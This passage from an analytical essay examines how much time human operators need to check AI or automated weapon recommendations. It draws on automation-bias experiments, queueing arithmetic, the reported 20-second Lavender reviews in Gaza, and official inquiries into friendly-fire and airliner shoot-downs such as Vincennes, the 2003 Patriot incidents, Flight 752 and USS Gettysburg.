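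The argument includes no measured times, so it shows only that the gain could disappear. Leaders would have to check a warning from older sensors too, so only the extra time needed to check the AI's warning reduces the gain.

### Automation bias

Sharkey rejected the confirm button because operators come to trust the machine too much. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error caused by this automation bias. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't point it out. In an error of commission, the kind a confirm button mainly invites, a person follows the machine's advice although other evidence contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found both in a simulated flight task in 1999 (*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*). Some participants followed wrong advice even when instruments they knew to be fully reliable contradicted it.

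Amoroso and colleagues list several possible causes. One, which Sharkey also described, is the habit of overlooking missing evidence. The operator can see the recommendation but may have to search for reasons to doubt it. The recommendation also acts as an anchor, so her own estimate tends to stay close to it. She is also personally at fault if she overrides the machine and turns out to be wrong, but she can blame the machine if she accepts bad advice.

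Training doesn't remove automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares Airbus and Boeing cockpit designs and concludes that interfaces contribute to the bias even among trained pilots.

People can also make the opposite mistake and distrust a machine too early, which is called algorithm aversion. It isn't clear whether this or automation bias is more common among soldiers. Samotin (2026), who tested for automation bias in the military with a survey experiment, describes the existing evidence on how militaries interact with AI as limited.

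### The steps of a check

To check a recommendation, the operator reads it, finds evidence independent of it, compares the two and answers. The illustrative times below include 2 seconds for reading, 3 for comparing and 1 for answering. Only the time spent finding evidence varies.

| Where the independent evidence is | Time to find it | Whole check |
|---|---|---|
| On the same screen | 1 s | 7 s |
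| On another display | 5 s | 11 s |
| With a pilot who must answer a radio call | 15 s | 21 s |
| Nowhere within reach | – | no check possible |

An operator who has to consult another display gains little from a window slightly shorter than 11 seconds. She can read the recommendation and respond in 3 seconds. If she has 7, she can also start looking for the evidence, but she has to answer before she can compare it with anything, so the extra 4 seconds delay her decision without making it depend any more on the target.

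If the screen shows only the machine's conclusion, the operator can check it only against what she already knows, for instance that an airliner is due. This takes a moment, so she would be no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones after a minute than after five seconds.

Many systems also show a confidence figure or an explanation. An operator who refuses every recommendation with a confidence below 80% may well stop more wrong ones than right ones, which gives her a d′ above zero. But software could apply the same rule, so a tester would have to compare her decisions with the rule's to find out what she adds.

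*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that explanations made people less likely to accept wrong advice in some experiments and more likely in others. An explanation usually draws on the same data as the recommendation, so it can repeat errors in that data. If the radar has merged two aircraft into one track, for example, the explanation might cite a sudden dive that neither aircraft made.

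### What happens when people have less time

The study closest to weapons control is *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007). Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman had 18 people choose which friendly unit should attack which enemy target. One version of the computer aid only organised the information, while three others recommended decisions to varying degrees. The aid was right either 80% or 60% of the time.

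People decided faster with the aid than without it when it was right, but their accuracy fell when it was wrong. When the aid was 80% reliable, its errors reduced accuracy more if it recommended a decision than if it only organised the information. At 60% reliability, errors by both kinds of aid reduced accuracy. Rovira and colleagues advise designers who can't guarantee reliable recommendations to let users inspect the raw data. The experiment didn't compare deadlines, so it can't show how many seconds that inspection needs.

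Rieger and Manzey varied the deadline in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2022). Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to search each X-ray image of luggage for dangerous items. They worked with a highly reliable aid, a less reliable one or none. In the first experiment, the aid gave its advice before the inspection, and people did worse with 4.5 seconds whether or not they had an aid. In the second, the advice came after the inspection, and the shorter time hurt only the people without an aid.

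Neither experiment found that time pressure helped people by making them rely more on the aid, which could happen when the aid is more accurate than they are. People using the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

Mastrianni and colleagues describe two experiments whose results appear to conflict. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI's prediction of a student's performance at the start of each task. When the prediction was wrong, people with more time were more likely to give an answer far enough from it. Cao and colleagues had people answer first, in tasks such as estimating a count, and then showed them the AI's recommendation, which they were more likely to accept when they had more time.

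| Experiment | When the advice came | Effect of having less time |
|---|---|---|
| Rastogi and colleagues | at the start | wrong advice corrected less often |
| Cao and colleagues | after the person's first answer | advice accepted less often |
| Rieger and Manzey, first experiment | before the inspection | worse results with or without the aid |
| Rieger and Manzey, second experiment | after the inspection | worse results only without the aid |

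The first two results are consistent if people in a hurry tend to keep whichever answer came first. Time pressure would then make people rely more on the machine when it answers first and less when they do. In Rieger and Manzey's second experiment, the deadline applied to the inspection, so people who had looked too briefly could still rely on the aid.

With a confirm button, the operator normally sees the machine's recommendation before forming a judgement. Having the operator decide first would keep that judgement independent, but would lose the time the recommendation was meant to save. Swaroop and colleagues measured this trade-off in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), using a task in which people chose medicines. Under time pressure, people who saw the AI's advice before deciding answered faster than those who saw it afterwards, with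 similar accuracy. That would be enough to justify early advice in many jobs, but not for weapons, because two groups can have the same overall accuracy while one accepts more wrong recommendations and the other rejects more right ones.

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (2010), Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues had participants match Tomahawk cruise missiles to missions with the help of software. They expected participants to rely more on the software under time pressure. Participants under pressure did use it significantly more often, but their problem-solving strategies showed no statistically significant change. The increased use doesn't mean they accepted the software's answers unchecked.

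All of these tasks were simpler than identifying an aircraft. The participants in the three experiments that Mastrianni and colleagues review were not experts at their tasks, and experts might do better.

### Doctors with a few seconds to spare

Mastrianni and colleagues tested 35 surgeons, physicians and other medical staff on 12 simulated cases of badly injured children. The participants had limited time to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They worked without AI, with a display that summarised the patient's data, or with the same display plus a recommendation. The researchers controlled the recommendations and made some of them wrong.

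Staff were more likely to decide correctly with the AI summary and recommendation than with no AI. The summary alone made no significant difference compared with no AI, but it wasn't significantly worse than the summary with a recommendation. Neither version slowed decisions.

This is consistent with the idea that a proper check takes extra time, because the staff followed each case as it unfolded and often reached a first decision before the recommendation appeared at the end. They could then compare it at once with the opinion they already had. Similarly, an operator who has followed a track for a minute before the machine recommends anything has already done most of the check.

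The experiment also raised a problem of timing. Waiting gives the computer more information but leaves the crew less time to question its recommendation. The crew of the illustrative ship described earlier has 48 seconds for identification, verification and the fire-or-hold choice. If the computer makes a recommendation immediately, the crew has all 48 seconds to check it, but the recommendation may be poor. If the computer watches the track for another 30 seconds first, the recommendation is probably better, but the crew has 18 seconds left.

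### When the check makes things worse

The finding that a person and an aid together often do worse than the aid alone follows from simple arithmetic. Let p be the share of recommendations that are right, c the share of wrong ones that the operator stops, and f the share of right ones that she refuses by mistake. Her check reduces the total number of errors only if:

(1 − p) × c > p × f

When the machine is right 90% of the time, the share of wrong recommendations the operator stops (c) has to be more than nine times the share of right ones the operator mistakenly refuses (f). When the machine is right 99% of the time, c has to be more than 99 times f. An operator who mistakenly refuses 1% of that machine's right recommendations would have to stop 99% of the wrong ones to break even.

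This argument for leaving out the human check assumes that all errors are equally bad, which is rarely true with weapons. If shooting down an airliner is 20 times as bad as failing to fire at a real threat, the left-hand side of the inequality is multiplied by 20, and the same operator needs to stop only about 5% of the wrong recommendations to break even. If the threat is a missile that would sink the ship, failing to fire may be the worse error, and a hurried check is then less useful.

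### A working estimate

None of these experiments measured how long someone takes to verify a weapon system's recommendation. The closest evidence comes from tasks with one picture to inspect. Navy airmen did nearly as well with 4 seconds per ship as with 6, while the luggage screeners did clearly worse with 4.5 seconds than with 9. If we allow 4 to 9 seconds to inspect the picture, 2 to read the recommendation and 1 to answer, the check takes 7 to 12 seconds.

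That estimate assumes the evidence is already on the screen and good enough to decide on. If the operator has to open another display or wait for a reply, that delay adds to the total. An operator who has already been following the track may need only a second or two for a last look.

### Twenty seconds a case is 180 cases an hour

A reviewer with 20 seconds per case has more time than this estimate calls for, but she may have to start the next case immediately. At that pace, with no breaks, she reviews 180 cases an hour. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, she sees 18 wrong ones every hour.

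| Time per case | Cases per reviewer per hour | Reviewers needed for 180 cases an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 180 | 1 |
| 1 min | 60 | 3 |
| 5 min | 12 | 15 |
| 30 min | 2 | 90 |

When a machine produces targets faster, either more people must review them or each case gets less time. Long sessions are also a problem, since the students who matched faces in an earlier experiment caught fewer mismatches as the session went on, whatever the time limit.

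Queues put additional pressure on a careful reviewer. Suppose a case arrives every 25 seconds on average, and both the arrivals and the review times vary randomly. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time from a case's arrival to its answer is:

1 / (1/s − 1/a)

Here s is the average review time and a is the average gap between arrivals. A reviewer who takes 20 seconds per case clears a case 100 seconds after it arrives, on average. If she takes more care and spends 24 seconds per case, the average rises sixfold, to 600 seconds. Her superiors are likely to notice the delay before any improvement in accuracy.

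### The 20-second reviews in Gaza

The best-known report of such reviews is *'Lavender'*, which the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published in +972 Magazine in April 2024. It is based on interviews with anonymous Israeli intelligence officers and covers the Israeli military's bombing of Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. According to the article, a system called Lavender marked people as suspected militants. One officer said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and that he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male.

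The article also reported that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, sometimes marking people with loose or no connections to militant groups.

The Israeli military rejected this account. In a statement that the *Guardian* published in April 2024, it said it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It added that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the target meets the legal definitions.

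Both accounts could be partly true, since the military described what its rules require and the officers reported what they did. The 20 seconds is one person's estimate of his own routine, not an average for the whole force.

If the description is accurate, what the reviewer checks matters more than how long he takes. Checking only that a target is male can catch the machine's error when it has marked a woman, but not when it has marked a male civilian, who passes the check as a militant would. Suppose ten recommendations out of a hundred are wrong and two of those ten concern women. The reviewer rejects those two and approves the other eight, and he would do the same with 20 minutes if he still checked only that the target was male.

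Amoroso and colleagues argue that the reported practice breaks the legal duty to take precautions in attack. They add that a military that knows of a 10% error rate accepts the "virtual certainty" of hitting people it may not attack. Their first point is persuasive if the press account is right, because the reviewers skipped checks they could have made. The second is harder to establish, because 10% is the error rate of the machine's list, and the share of wrongful strikes depends on what reviewers and commanders removed from it. Any large bombing campaign is also almost certain to make some mistakes, and the legal test is whether the attackers did what was feasible to avoid them.

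### Scarce time that commanders create

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish inherent from induced scarcity of time. Their example of inherent scarcity is nuclear warning, because a missile's flight time sets the limit, and their example of induced scarcity is Gaza. They cite an earlier +972 report in which a source compared the work to a factory and said superiors judged the staff by how many targets they generated. According to the same report, output had risen from 50 targets a year to 100 a day.

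At a hundred targets a day, one reviewer working an eight-hour shift would have 288 seconds for each, and ten reviewers would have 48 minutes. The hundred-a-day figure is for a different system from Lavender, which reportedly marked as many as 37,000 people. Spending five minutes on each of them would take 20 reviewers about 19 eight-hour days. Five minutes may be far too short to establish that someone is a militant, and intelligence about a person's location can go out of date. But these calculations suggest that a review time of 20 seconds would reflect staffing and priorities more than any physical limit.

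A crew defending a ship can't get more time to check a recommendation by hiring more people. Most criticism of AI targeting doesn't clearly separate this situation from those where hiring would help. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) criticise this habit more generally in *Stop Saying "AI"*. They point out that an objection to one military system often doesn't apply to another, and ask critics to name the system they mean.

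To make human control more meaningful, Amoroso and colleagues recommend training in scepticism, clearly assigned responsibilities and interfaces that slow users down at high-stakes decisions. They set no minimum number of seconds. Mastrianni and colleagues cite experiments in which users had to wait for the AI's advice or give a provisional answer first. These measures can make people accept less advice, whether it is right or wrong. In signal detection terms, their threshold for accepting advice becomes stricter, but their d′, or ability to tell right advice from wrong, does not rise. A delay with this effect would stop some wrong strikes, but only because people would reject more recommendations overall, including correct ones.

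### The Washington hearing

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US Congress held a hearing on human rights and military AI, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, on 16 September 2026. Its record includes Abraham's article on Lavender. Oliverio reported that the witnesses, who came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university, told the commission that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI.

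Lenta.ru's *Конгрессу США рассказали об опасном аспекте развития ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of that report, quotes its conclusion that the growing problem is whether the person deciding has enough time, information and authority to make a meaningful choice. A minimum number of seconds would address only the lack of time. The reviewer who checks only whether a target is male lacks information, and one whose superiors count approvals may lack authority.

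Some critics want to limit the pace of decisions. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) sets out conditions for ending a moratorium, including that the speed and scale of military systems stay "within the cognitive capacities of users". This condition is closer to a limit on volume than to a minimum time per decision. For target lists, a volume limit is probably more useful, because a law that guaranteed 20 seconds per target would still permit 180 targets an hour.

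The Pentagon has used many AI decision-support systems to plan strikes in the war with Iran, according to Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

Some retired American generals welcome the use of AI in target selection. Votel told Task & Purpose that he favours it because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people can. This is a sound argument for using machines to search, since no staff could read everything that modern sensors collect. David Deptula, who planned much of the air campaign against Iraq in 1991, distinguishes AI that supports the "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to striking it) from AI that controls it. A program that only lists targets counts as support. But if its reviewers approve nearly every name after 20 seconds, the program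 has in practice chosen most of the people who will be attacked.

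## What real engagements show about time and error

Official inquiries provide the best evidence of how crews under attack use the seconds they have to decide whether to fire. Most of these inquiries concern shots that hit the wrong aircraft.

### USS Vincennes: 3 minutes and 40 seconds

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner took off from an airport that the Iranian military also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter coming to attack them.

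The US Navy's formal investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the events from the recordings of the ship's Aegis system. About seven minutes passed between the airliner's take-off and the launch. The captain, Will Rogers, first learned that the aircraft might be a threat about 3 minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire.

Much of what his crew told him in that time was wrong. The airliner was climbing steadily and sending a civilian transponder code, but people in the combat information center called out that it was descending and speeding up. One operator also read a military IFF code. Fogarty's team thought he had probably left the query aimed at the airport after the airliner moved on, and so picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground.

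The correct altitude was available on the consoles throughout, and an operator could have read it twice, a few seconds apart, to see whether the aircraft was climbing. Someone suggested it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the remark.

Fogarty's team suspected "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new data to the events they expect. The crew had good reason to expect an attack. A year earlier, the frigate USS Stark had not fired at an Iraqi jet before the jet's missiles hit the ship and killed 37 sailors.

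The software may have added to the confusion. Fox, Stephenson and colleagues point out in *Predictors of Human Efficiency in Radar Detection Tasks* that Aegis can reassign track numbers, while a person keeps associating a number with the same aircraft. The airliner's number changed during the engagement. Some later analysts suspect that the reports of a descent came from someone who had looked up the old number, which by then belonged to another aircraft.

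Fogarty's team considered the shortage of time important, and 220 seconds is short for a captain who is also running a gun battle. But the captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, who had no gunboats to fight, followed the same aircraft during the same minutes and judged it no threat. More time might have saved the airliner if someone had used it to recheck the altitude, but one person with no other task could have rechecked it in the time available.

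### The Tornado: about a minute, not ten seconds

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on enemy radar, and the screen showed it coming straight at the battery.

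The crew that fired the missile had about one minute to decide whether to engage, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF board of inquiry's findings. FlightGlobal reported a little under a minute. People who argue about human control often cite this case as an example of an impossibly short deadline. ARI gives the operator less than ten seconds between detecting the target and the missile's impact, but names no source.

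The shorter figure is also hard to reconcile with the distance. FlightGlobal reported that the battery hit the Tornado from 25 km away. To cover that distance in ten seconds, the interceptor would have had to average 2,500 metres per second, over seven times the speed of sound, and the crew would have had no time to detect the jet or decide whether to fire.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied both of the Patriot's 2003 friendly-fire incidents for the US Army, quotes a general who asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The remark is about Patriot duty as a whole, and although it is consistent with the British figure of one minute, it is too imprecise to confirm it.

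The crew did make a check. They sent an IFF query and got no answer. Patriot could use two kinds of query, and neither could have worked that night:

- **Encrypted (Mode 4):** the battery's equipment was working, but the board concluded that the Tornado's had failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit didn't show.
- **Unencrypted (Mode 1):** all coalition aircraft used this code, but nobody had loaded the codes into the battery's equipment.

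Asking someone with a wider view of the sky would have been a better check. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board thought a better picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

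The board found that the Tornado had just begun its descent, which happened to match the computer's very broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile. If the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The Ministry of Defence summary doesn't say how long a delay was needed. The benefit would have come from new evidence, as with the Stinger teams who had to wait for a distant jet to come closer, so spending the same seconds rereading the symbol would not have helped the crew.

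Waiting would also have gone against the crew's training, which taught them to engage early and trust the system. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) traces this culture to the 1991 Gulf War, when apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles made the Army confident in Patriot. Operational tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but crews weren't taught this in training. The board found that this crew had practised recognising generic threats and had done little to prepare for false alarms.

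So the crew had perhaps 50 seconds more than the popular account allows, and a doctrine that discouraged them from using them.

### The F/A-18: an order to get ready

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted targets checked again before any further launch. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, and an automatic mode, with a human on the loop. The units stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. A launcher on standby can't fire, so the computer could keep tracking and assigning targets while people controlled whether a missile could be launched.

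The arrangement failed within two weeks. Hawley describes what happened:

1. A battery's radar picked up electromagnetic interference, and the computer reported a ballistic missile that did not exist.
2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."
3. The director meant this as preparation, with the decision to fire still to come.
4. The batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the standby setting was the only thing holding them back. The first launcher to become ready fired.
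5. The interceptor, which switches on its own seeker near the end of its flight, looked for the missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

The pilot died. Hawley thinks the director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. He also doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft.

The director wrongly believed that a missile was coming and that readying the launchers would not launch anything. A longer wait before the order might have revealed that there was no missile, since a track made of interference may fade, but it would not have corrected the mistake about the launchers. In semi-automatic mode the same order would have been harmless, because a person would still have had to approve the shot. This case is a good argument for requiring a separate confirmation, but it provides very little evidence about how many seconds that confirmation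 should last.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to abort the interceptor in flight, which the Patriot system lets crews do. Hawley objected that the board was judging with hindsight. If a crew can abort an interceptor, it still has most of the flight time after launch to correct a mistaken shot.

The Air Force then took away the Patriot units' authority to fire even in self-defence, so every shot needed Air Force approval. Hawley considers this impractical against ballistic missiles, because they often arrive before anyone could get an answer. He says the rule took Patriot out of the fighting and that the Army was lucky Iraq had no more missiles to fire. The restrictions were still largely in place when he wrote in 2017.

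### Flight 752: "ten seconds"

Early on 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air defence unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, killing all 176 people on board. The Boeing 737 had just taken off from the city's main airport.

Three days later Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, said on television that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile 19 km away. The operator needed a superior's approval to fire but could not get through, and had ten seconds to decide.

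The final report of Iran's civil aviation authority, published in March 2021, gives a longer sequence. The operator detected the aircraft about 45 seconds before firing. About 25 seconds after detecting it, the operator tried to report it to the coordination center, but the message never got through. The operator fired about 20 seconds later, having received no reply. The unit's procedures required an operator who couldn't reach the center to hold fire.

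Both accounts come from the Iranian state, which had an interest in making the error look understandable. They may not contradict each other, since ten seconds could be the time the operator thought was left after trying the radio. It can't be the flight time of the supposed missile, because a cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second would take 76 seconds to cover 19 km.

The more serious error happened before either clock started. Soldiers had moved the launch vehicle during the night and failed to realign its north reference, leaving it wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport to the south-east therefore appeared to be approaching from the west. The operator could still have noticed that the target was gaining height, which would be odd for an attacking cruise missile.

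More time alone probably would not have helped, because the operator had about 30 seconds after the first launch and then, seeing that the target was still flying, launched a second missile. A working radio would have helped more. The military had cleared the flight before it left, so somebody at the other end could have known what it was. A Canadian government team that examined the case in 2021 found no evidence that the shoot-down was premeditated, and put much of the blame on higher authorities, who had left the airspace open to airliners while expecting an attack.

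### USS Gettysburg: two shots in about a minute

The best-documented recent case took place in the Red Sea, where the Houthi movement in Yemen had been attacking ships for more than a year. Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at them.

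The two launches came between 23:25 and 23:26, according to Marine Corps Times, which drew on the Navy investigation released in December 2025. The first missile destroyed a jet whose two crew members had ejected moments before. The second missed its target by one or two aircraft lengths.

Gettysburg had two main ways of telling that an aircraft was friendly, and both had been failing. Link 16, the data network through which ships and jets share their positions, had been dropping out for weeks and went down for about three hours that evening. The IFF system was worse, with several intermittent faults that included showing out-of-date replies, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships too.

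The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new watch had taken over while the jets were on their way back, and that its members did not know about the IFF fault. They interpreted a missing reply as they would have on a working system.

Gettysburg was in charge of the strike group's air defence but had sailed with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. It took no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen. The carrier's air wing had prepared an air defence briefing, but the commander responsible had not fully approved it, and it did not reach every unit. The Houthis then retaliated sooner than expected, and the strike group reassigned some of its strike jets to hunting drones and missiles. Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised enough to call his superiors about it.

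Around the same time, Gettysburg's helicopter was landing, so the crew had to reduce the ship's radar coverage until shortly before the shots. The radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar. Some messages about returning aircraft went unacknowledged, and observers on the cruiser concluded that all the friendly jets had landed. When two more jets appeared, the crew tagged them as "unknown" and then came to see them as missiles.

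Neither Marine Corps Times nor TWZ reports how many seconds passed between the hostile label and the first launch, the figure that matters most for judging how long the captain had to decide. But both give a good account of what followed.

At 23:25 a military lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly symbols on what the group had taken for a cruise missile. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." In the first jet, the pilot and weapons officer had watched the missile rise from the cruiser and assumed it was aimed at a drone until it turned towards them. The crew of the second jet, which had just refuelled from the first, saw the explosion and then another launch. They nearly ejected, but the pilot asked for one more second, saw the missile's motor burn out and stayed in the aircraft.

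For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain, the officer running the strike group's watch, gave no order to hold fire, cease fire or call off a missile in flight. TWZ also reports that people on the cruiser ignored or did not hear calls to stop. An order could hardly have come in time to save the first jet, but a quick one might have prevented the second shot or diverted its missile. It would also have protected a third Super Hornet, which the crew had targeted but didn't fire on.

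Investigators held the captain, Hodges, responsible. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'* quotes their conclusion that his decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him. They wrote that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. The Navy had already removed him from command in January 2025.

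The Washington Times mentions "multiple data points" he might have used, which pointed to friendly aircraft. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a blog post from Station HYPO, says more specifically that one operator recognised a jet by its radar emissions. He apparently reported this by pressing a button, and the report got stuck in the computer system. If that is true, someone on board had identified the jet correctly and could have told the others by shouting across the room. A blog post is weak evidence, but the account fits the official criticism that nobody on the cruiser spoke up forcefully enough.

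U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), gives the causes as too little joint training, the lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the strike group. It doesn't mention a shortage of time. Extra seconds would probably have helped only someone who already doubted that the jets had landed or that the IFF was working.

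### Nine to fifteen seconds

Other American captains in the same sea describe deciding successfully in much less time. In Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks*, a transcript of a *60 Minutes* report from February 2024, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper says that a destroyer captain has about 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot down an anti-ship ballistic missile. Commander Justin Smith of USS Mason gives the same range and adds that his crew sees the missile when it is one to two minutes away. Jeremy Robertson, who commanded USS Carney, told reporters that the response took 9 to 20 seconds "from start to finish" (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*).

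These are round figures from interviews. Cooper and Smith give exactly the same range, which suggests that it circulates in the Navy, so it may be one estimate rather than two.

The figures are at least plausible. Cooper put the missile's speed at about 3,000 miles per hour, or 1,340 metres per second. At that speed, it covers 80 to 160 km in one to two minutes, and 12 to 20 km while the captain decides. The rest of the warning time is presumably needed for forming a track and for the interceptor's flight.

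Nine seconds can be enough here, when 220 were too few on the Vincennes, because the captains were answering an easier question. No airliner or friendly jet flies at five times the speed of sound, so a missile can mostly be identified by its speed and height before the captain is involved. Robertson said the captain still had to determine whether the missile was inbound, whether it was within reach of the ship's weapons, and whether anyone out on deck might get hurt. The crews also had some warning. Rear Admiral Mark Miguez said that Houthi surveillance drones tended to appear 5 or 10 minutes before an attack.

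A needless shot at a real ballistic missile mainly wastes an interceptor, which can cost $4 million, so it is reasonable to fire on modest evidence. A captain who does so may still be exercising judgment. Relying on this reasoning too much is risky, because the 2003 F/A-18 engagement also began with a track that the computer had wrongly labelled a ballistic missile.

Gettysburg's crew faced the harder problem because a cruise missile and a jet coming in to land can have similar speeds and heights, and a ship that sails with a carrier has friendly jets around it all the time.

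### Too little time, or a false belief

The five mistaken shoot-downs look different side by side.

| Case | Time before firing | False belief | What could have corrected it | Would more seconds have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | 220 s after the captain's first warning | A fighter was diving at the ship | The altitude on the consoles | Possibly, if someone had reread it |
| Tornado | About 60 s available | An anti-radiation missile was coming | The changing flight path, a wider radar picture | Probably |
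| F/A-18 | Unknown | A missile was coming, and readying launchers was safe | Knowing the batteries' mode | Not without a separate step before launch |
| Flight 752 | About 45 s | A cruise missile was coming from the west | The target's climb, a working radio link | Doubtful |
| Gettysburg | Unknown | All friendly jets had landed and IFF worked | The state of the IFF, other data on board | Little, unless someone doubted the belief |

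An error comes from too little time if the operator would have corrected it by continuing the same work for longer, and from a false belief if the operator had no reason to continue. The practical way to tell them apart is to compare how long the missing check would have taken with how long the operator had. Verifying a recommendation against evidence already on the screen takes perhaps 7 to 12 seconds. Rogers had 220 seconds, so time can't be the main reason that nobody caught the altitude error. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have had to call another battery, have it call headquarters and wait for the answer. That could easily have used up their minute, so they were short of time, mostly because equipment hadn't arrived.

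False beliefs also change what the evidence on the screen is worth. The blank where an IFF reply should be is a good example. Suppose one unknown track in five is hostile, hostile aircraft never reply, and a friendly aircraft fails to reply 2% of the time. A blank is then 50 times as likely from a hostile aircraft as from a friendly one. The odds of a threat go from 1 to 4 before the query to 50 to 4 after it, which is a probability of 93%. Now suppose the equipment is faulty and misses half of all friendly aircraft. A blank is only twice as likely from a hostile one, and the probability is 33%. (All these numbers are invented.)

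The screen looks the same whether the IFF is working or faulty. An operator who believes it is working could study the blank response for a minute and still be 93% sure. She needs one sentence from the previous watch saying that the IFF is unreliable, and she needs it at the handover, before any track appears.

Some of these beliefs were months or years old. The Army had taught its Patriot crews to trust the system's classification, and Hawley warns against blaming the operators for doing what they were rewarded for in training. Since 2003 the Army has taught trainees to query the system and test its answers. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, especially when events did not go as planned. He concluded that an automated system run by a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

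Time does matter. A tight deadline makes people less likely to question what they already believe, and the Patriot cases fit well with the automation bias found in laboratory studies. A later deadline also leaves more time for a chance event to prevent a mistake, such as a track turning, a transponder coming back on or a colleague looking up. None of the inquiries could measure how often that would have happened.

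### The shots that nobody investigates

These cases are a badly skewed sample, because navies and armies investigate when they kill the wrong people, while a correct decision made in ten seconds usually leaves only a line in a log. Researchers have closely examined only a few correct decisions, including the British destroyer HMS Gloucester's decision to shoot down an Iraqi missile in 1991.

American Patriot units engaged 11 targets in Iraq in 2003, by Hawley's count. They shot down nine ballistic missiles, and the other two targets were the Tornado and the F/A-18. The inquiries cover only those two failures and leave out the nine successes, though the Army still considered two failures in 11 engagements unacceptable. The Carney alone engaged Houthi weapons 51 times, according to Nieberg, and most of those decisions will never have a published timeline.

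The captains' interviews are skewed the other way, because they come from officers whose ships survived and whose crews, as far as anyone knows, hit nothing they shouldn't have. A captain who fired at everything within nine seconds could have given the same interview if every target had been hostile.

The record of failures is still growing. On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a military statement quoted in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). An investigation may eventually establish how many seconds the decision to fire took, but it will not show how many pilots that week looked at a similar target for the same length of time and held fire.

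Nobody can work out a crew's d′ without counting those held shots, but a friendly jet that lands safely generates no report. Hawley mentions anecdotal "close calls" with Patriot in 1991, but nobody seems to have counted them. In a rare recorded example, Gettysburg's crew targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire. Marine Corps Times doesn't report who or what stopped them.

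## Can a decision of a few seconds still be a judgment?

American captains in the Red Sea say they had 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot at a ballistic missile. Some critics of autonomous weapons think nobody can control a weapon by deciding that quickly. If the critics are right, giving the operator slightly longer to confirm would change little, because she would still be consenting to something she had no time to think about.

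### The argument from speed

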